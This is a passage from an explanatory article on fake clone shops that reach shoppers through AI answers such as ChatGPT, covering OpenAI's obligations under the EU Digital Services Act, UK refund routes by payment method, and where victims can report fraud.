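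OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those related to the spread of illegal content and to fundamental rights. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 6% of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

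The Commission's announcement doesn't name fraud or fake shops either. The Digital Services Act should still cover them, since its definition of illegal content includes unlawful sales of products and its list of fundamental rights at risk includes consumer protection. It is less clear how much OpenAI will have to do. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the company over the following months.

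The EU rules don't protect shoppers in Britain, where Russell & Bromley and Dunelm have most of their customers. Those shoppers may still benefit if OpenAI makes the same changes everywhere, which is often simpler than running two versions of a search system. But OpenAI could apply some safeguards only in the EU.

Regulation would be most useful here if it made AI companies publish data. Ofcom or the Commission could require them to report how often their shopping answers link to fake shops. Companies would still choose their own safeguards, but it would be obvious which safeguards worked.

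### Getting the money back

A victim's chance of a refund depends mainly on how they paid, and not on whether the link came from ChatGPT, Google or an advert. The sums in clone-shop fraud are often small, which matters because some of the strongest protections have a minimum. Suppose a clone offers a £250 handbag at 80% off, so that the victim pays £50:

| Payment | Route to a refund | Main limits | The £50 handbag |
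|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 | Item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000 | Not covered |
| Credit or debit card | Chargeback | Card networks' rules rather than a legal right; usually 120 days to claim | Usually possible |
| UK bank transfer | Mandatory reimbursement by banks | Up to £85,000 under the scheme that began in October 2024; bank may deduct up to £100 | Victim may get nothing |
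| PayPal "Goods and Services" | PayPal's buyer protection | PayPal's own rules; usually 180 days to claim | Usually possible |

Section 75 makes the credit card company jointly responsible with the seller for a breach of contract or a false description. This is very useful against a clone shop, because the seller has usually disappeared but the buyer can still claim from the card company. The limits apply to the price of each item, so two £60 bags in one order don't qualify. A fraudster's huge discounts will therefore often bring an item's price below the threshold.

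Chargeback is the most useful route for small orders. The victim asks their bank to reclaim the money from the seller's bank because the goods never came. The seller can dispute the claim, and some fraudsters send a cheap item to get proof of delivery. On its customer page, Next also pointed people with undelivered orders from the real Russell & Bromley towards their card protection, so the same route can help customers of both a failed shop and its clone.

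Bank transfers used to be the worst way to pay, and TechSpot lists a demand for one among the familiar signs of a fraudulent site. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a transfer within the country, normally within five business days. Victims have 13 months to claim. A bank can refuse someone who was grossly negligent, and the rules don't cover transfers abroad. Unless the customer's vulnerability contributed to the fraud, the bank can also deduct an excess of up to £100, which could leave no refund on a £50 handbag.

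NTS and Lipson both recommend payment methods that limit the damage, but the methods protect against different things. A digital wallet or virtual card hides the shopper's main card number from the fraudster, which prevents later misuse but doesn't stop the first payment. PayPal offers its own protection, but paying through it with a credit card can break the direct link between the card company and the seller that section 75 requires. Paying directly by credit card is usually the better choice for an item over £100 from an unfamiliar shop. If a fraudster later uses the card details for other purchases, the bank must normally refund those separately as unauthorised payments.

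These rules also affect who has a reason to prevent the fraud. When a bank reimburses a transfer, the victim's bank and the receiving bank split the cost equally, so a bank that lets fraudsters open accounts bears part of the loss. An AI company that sends the victim to the shop pays nothing, and making it contribute would give it a strong reason to check its links. Which? put the losses to purchase scams in a single festive season at more than £13 million. However, someone would have to prove where each victim found the shop, and an AI company charged for every bad link might stop recommending small shops. A fairer rule might charge it only for links it kept showing after someone reported them.

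Anyone who has paid a clone shop should contact their bank or card company first, because a quick call may stop the payment or further use of the card. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, they can then report the crime to Report Fraud, the national police service for reporting fraud. In Scotland, they can call the police on 101. The Citizens Advice consumer service gives advice on 0808 223 1133. The National Cyber Security Centre takes reports of suspicious websites, and Which? reported the Joules clones to it. If the link came from ChatGPT, it is also worth reporting it through OpenAI's form and keeping a screenshot of the conversation showing the link, because the same question may get a different answer the next day.
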